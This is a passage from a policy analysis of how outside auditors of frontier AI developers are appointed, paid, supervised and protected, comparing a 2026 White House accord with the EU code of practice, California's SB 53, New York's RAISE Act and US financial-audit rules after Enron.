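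None of METR's reviews could include the phrase "whether due to error or fraud". METR caught a miscounted survey answer and an omission from the public August report by reading material that Anthropic had given it. It had no independent record that would reliably have exposed an invented test score or a model left out of the company's records.

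## Who appoints, pays and supervises AI auditors

METR could review Anthropic only because Anthropic invited it, and the company kept the right to withhold evidence and redact the results. After Enron, Congress took many such choices away from the managers of listed companies. AI developers in the US still make nearly all of these choices themselves, though six companies have now promised the government they will hire outside auditors.

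### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page pledge about the safety of frontier models. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of control that each company accepted:

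1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved in the first three layers.

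A listed company has much the same arrangement for its accounts, with financial controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met officials from the president's AI task force. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it now owns. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

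Under these dates, the auditor could start a month before the company has standards to audit against, and the board committee could review compliance before the auditor has tested anything. The companies set no date for finishing the audit.

The auditor's job also became vaguer. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. In December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A testing firm might meet that description by attacking a finished model, without examining the controls or interviewing anyone.

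No company is legally required to do any of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The task force's 120-day review of the government's approach to AI began on 15 October and should end in mid-February. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

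A voluntary pledge can be faster than legislation. If the companies meet the December dates, they will have auditors about three months after signing, while Congress has not agreed on a bill. Investors or customers who relied on the public pledge might also sue a company that breaks it.

The signatories did not settle who may act as an auditor either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that they defined neither the qualifications an auditor needs nor what makes one independent, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, raises the concern that careless auditors will undercut careful ones. Schellman and A-LIGN both sell assurance and would gain from rules that favour established providers. But the accord does lack criteria for qualifications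 and independence, and it also gives nobody the job of inspecting auditors' work.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that supply general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models.

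According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption is practical while there are so few evaluators, but a developer that doesn't look hard may be more likely to qualify for it. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop its AI Office held on what should count as qualified and independent.

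Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so the developer does not always choose the evaluator. The AI Office sent its first requests for information three weeks after these powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

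California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to hire any. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

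Other states have considered audits. According to *AI Audits*, a memo comparing these laws and bills, Illinois's HB 3506 and Michigan's HB 4668 are the ones with rules on auditors' independence, their access and the publication of their reports. The memo argues for audits on the grounds that disclosure alone gives regulators, insurers and customers no way to verify a developer's claims in advance.

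| Regime | Must an outsider examine the developer or its models? | Can a public authority enforce the rules? | Who inspects the outsider's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Yes | No | Nobody |
| EU code of practice | Yes, with two exemptions | The code is voluntary, but the AI Act carries fines | No dedicated inspector |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Yes, from 2027 | Nobody |
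| Financial audits of US listed companies | Yes, every year | Yes | The PCAOB |

Proposed federal bills differ on whether private auditors should do the work. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would have the Department of Energy run an evaluation programme, and would bar developers from releasing advanced models unless they took part. Anthropic has circulated a draft that gives private evaluators more freedom. The Next Web (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, October 2026) reported that evaluators would need no licence under the draft and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

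### Who selects the auditor

A developer has some good reasons to choose its own auditor. It knows which firms understand its systems and can keep its secrets, and a poor choice could waste months of its engineers' time. But it can also look for the auditor who will ask the fewest questions. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

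The simplest remedy is to have the board's audit committee appoint the auditor, as Congress required after Enron. Under the accord, the board committee receives the auditor's reports but cannot hire or dismiss the auditor. The signatories could give it that power without waiting for a law. This would help least where one person controls the board, as at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes and can choose the directors.

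A regulator could assign auditors instead, either directly or at random from an approved list. A developer could then no longer reward a lenient auditor with another contract. However, a bad match is more likely in AI than in accounting, because an expert on biological weapons may know little about how a developer monitors its own agents. A government might also choose auditors to favour or punish a company.

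No matter who appoints the auditor, developers would gain less from shopping around if standard contracts gave every auditor the same minimum access and the same right to publish. Developers and evaluators now negotiate their terms privately, and in some cases the public does not learn the evaluator's name. US listed companies have to announce a change of auditor and disclose recent disagreements with the old one. A similar rule would let outsiders see when an AI developer had replaced an auditor after a disagreement.

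### Who pays

AI evaluators get most of their money from donations and from fees that developers pay. Donations reduce an evaluator's dependence on developers but don't eliminate it. METR, for example, took no payment from Anthropic but still needed its cooperation. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings to keep access to future models.

They list several other ways to pay for audits and do not recommend any one of them:

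| Who pays | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate the risk | They may care only about losses they have insured |
| A fund run by a regulator | The developer cannot withhold the fee | It usually needs a law, and politicians could interfere |
| Business customers in high-stakes fields | They depend on the model being safe | Each would rather let the others pay |
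| A levy on the whole industry | A small charge on each company could pay for many audits | The largest developers might control the body that spends it |

Brundage and colleagues think the first two deserve particular attention because an insurer or regulator wants an accurate answer more than a satisfied client. This argument is convincing for ordinary losses, such as a customer suing over faulty code, but less so for catastrophes. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $500 million accident as in a $50 billion one, so it has little reason to pay for an audit that distinguishes between them. Some insurers are asking regulators to let them exclude AI risks altogether.

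A levy would not have to be large. AAL-3 audits might cost several million dollars a year each, so $5 million from each of the accord's six signatories could cover a good part of the cost of auditing all six. The PCAOB already collects its budget this way, although its levy pays for inspecting auditors, not for the audits themselves.

There is little evidence on how well these alternatives work, but one experiment tested several of them together. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year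 the auditors earned more for accurate readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limits, and the plants they audited polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of the payment method. Repeat measurements are also easier to arrange for a chimney than for an AI developer, since anyone with the right equipment can measure smoke. Still, the results suggest that many of the original auditors knew how to get the right answer but had a reason not to report it.

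Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards a new payment model by the end of 2026, which is also the accord's deadline for hiring auditors. The signatories have not arranged for anyone else to pay the auditors.

### Consulting, shares and dependence on one client

An auditor who designs a developer's safeguards and then audits them is checking its own work, as Andersen did at Enron. Brundage and colleagues want a strict separation between auditing and consulting. The argument against banning auditors from all consulting is that few people understand these systems, and those who are best at breaking a safeguard often know how to improve it. A reasonable compromise would let auditors report that a monitoring system misses certain attacks and suggest a fix, but not build the replacement and then audit it.

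Finance's limits on fees are harder to apply to AI audits. Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of their income. An AI auditor whose only clients were the accord's six signatories, paying equal fees, would get nearly 17% of its income from each, exceeding both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other clients.

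A threshold based on a whole firm's income can also miss how much one partner depends on a client. Enron's fees were well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but they mattered far more to the partner in charge of the audit. An AI audit firm would therefore need rules about how it pays and promotes the people who lead each audit.

Many of the people best qualified to audit AI companies own shares in them because they used to work there, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from directly holding shares in the client, but let other team members hold them if they disclose it. They would also let a developer's recent employees work on narrow technical questions under someone else's direction. A nominal lead auditor could then sign off on work done by a conflicted subcontractor, so they suggest the lead auditor personally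 sign the findings.

### An inspector for AI auditors

In 2021 the researcher Deborah Raji proposed an oversight board to certify AI auditors and set their standards. Her plan, described in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, would also guarantee certified auditors access to data and create a national system for reporting AI incidents. The incident reports would help determine what to audit first.

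Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit that could pay more than the government does, to help it compete with AI companies for staff. The body could inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their credentials, and a government would approve its standards. To keep the industry or a single government from controlling it, its board would include many people from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments could appoint and remove members.

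The inspector's most useful power might be to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If the two auditors reached different conclusions, the inspector could find out why. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the inspector could examine every audit each year, while the PCAOB has to select a small share of the audits it oversees for inspection.

The case against an inspector is partly practical. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI, and an inspector would take some of the best away from audits. Its standards might also be out of date by the time it agreed on them, because AI changes within months and standards usually take years. Brundage and colleagues would write lasting goals into the standards and leave the methods flexible. That gives auditors room to respond to new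 models, but also makes it harder for an inspector to prove that an auditor cut corners.

PCAOB inspectors still find serious deficiencies in many audits after more than 20 years, which is a reason not to expect too much from oversight of AI auditors. However, the deficiency rate for financial audits is public because the PCAOB inspects them, while nobody knows the equivalent rate for AI audits.

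Creating such a body would probably take a new law. Until then, Brundage and colleagues want developers, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public reports on the quality of AI audits, published at least quarterly. A watchdog that relied on developers for money would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors it judged.

### Licences, box-ticking and large firms

An inspector could also decide who may work as an auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest several levels of accreditation, with separate qualifications in subjects such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Graduate students and other academics could train as auditors, which would enlarge the pool. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work.

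Accreditation could make audits worse if it rewarded the wrong skills. An exam can test knowledge of the approved procedure much more easily than the ability to notice a problem nobody had anticipated. Developers who know the procedure can also prepare for it, and a model that passes every item on a checklist may still be dangerous. The people best at finding new weaknesses may be the least willing to do the paperwork.

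Licensing could also favour a few large firms, which can spread the cost of compliance across thousands of clients. Financial auditing already depends on four big firms. METR had an estimated 21 to 50 staff in January and Apollo Research 15 to 20. If a licence required a compliance department, these organisations might have to become subcontractors to accounting firms that know less about AI.

The best argument for the approach in Anthropic's draft is that, without a licence requirement, a small group that discovers a better test can start using it at once. But a developer could hire an incompetent auditor, and most customers would not realise it. Desai wants minimum qualifications, though she worries they could price smaller developers out of the market.

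Inspecting finished audits would target poor work more directly than demanding credentials in advance. A small auditor could enter the market easily and lose the right to practise if its work was poor. But inspectors would usually discover poor work after people had relied on the audit, so some minimum entry requirements would still make sense for auditors of models that could cause a catastrophe.

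### Penalties for misleading the auditor

Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars directors and officers of US listed companies from coercing, manipulating or misleading the auditor in order to make the accounts misleading. Signatories of the White House accord face no equivalent penalty for lying to an AI auditor.

Other laws cover part of the problem. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The ban does not specifically mention lies to an evaluator, but it might cover them. In the EU, the Commission can fine a company for giving it misleading information, but not for misleading a private auditor. The EU's maximum fine is also much larger, at 3% of turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

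Developers could object that researchers often change their minds about what a result means, and that fear of prosecution would make them answer every question through a lawyer, so auditors would learn less. A law could avoid most of this problem by punishing only deliberate deception. SB 53 already makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Auditors may also need protection from lawsuits. A developer whose share price fell after a critical report could sue an auditor with far less money, and victims of an accident might sue the auditor too. Brundage and colleagues fear that the threat of lawsuits would lead auditors to refuse to examine the riskiest systems. They favour limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, provided victims still have someone to sue. Germany increased auditors' liability after Wirecard, but it was dealing with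 large, established firms that could not easily leave the market.

### Internal auditors and the board

A company's internal auditors are meant to report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they check. Brundage and colleagues do not consider them independent enough to reassure the public. But internal auditors can see much more than an outside auditor can, and at WorldCom they uncovered the false entries that the outside auditor had missed.

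*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three things that internal auditors at a developer could examine: the model itself; the systems around it, such as access controls and logs; and the way the company makes decisions, such as who can overrule a safety committee. Tests of a model become outdated fastest and need the rarest skills. Reviews of decision-making stay valid longer and cost less, but cannot show whether a particular safeguard works.

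Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so three could be released between annual audits. More frequent audits would take up more of the safety team's time. Gomez and colleagues suggest varying the schedule, with quick reviews of fast-changing risks and less frequent reviews of the company's governance.

A developer can employ its internal auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Employees are less likely to leak secrets but may find it harder to criticise colleagues. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team led by an employee, who can control which outsiders see the most sensitive material. The outside firm should not also be the developer's external auditor. US law has banned that combination for listed companies since the Enron scandal, but the White House accord does not ban it.

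The EU code separates the people who manage a risk from those who check how well they manage it. Measure 8.1 requires a company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the whole process works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for assigning them. The accord makes a similar distinction between its first two layers, but in December the companies promised only an internal team to "monitor model safety". If that team runs the monitoring and also judges whether the monitoring works, the second layer adds very little.

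Reporting to the board protects internal auditors only if managers cannot punish them for what they report. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers gives employees a reason to ask who could dismiss the head of internal audit. The accord's signatories could leave that decision to the independent board committee, which would also control the audit team's budget and pay. The committee could also meet the internal and external auditors without executives present, so that auditors could report being refused a log or an interview.
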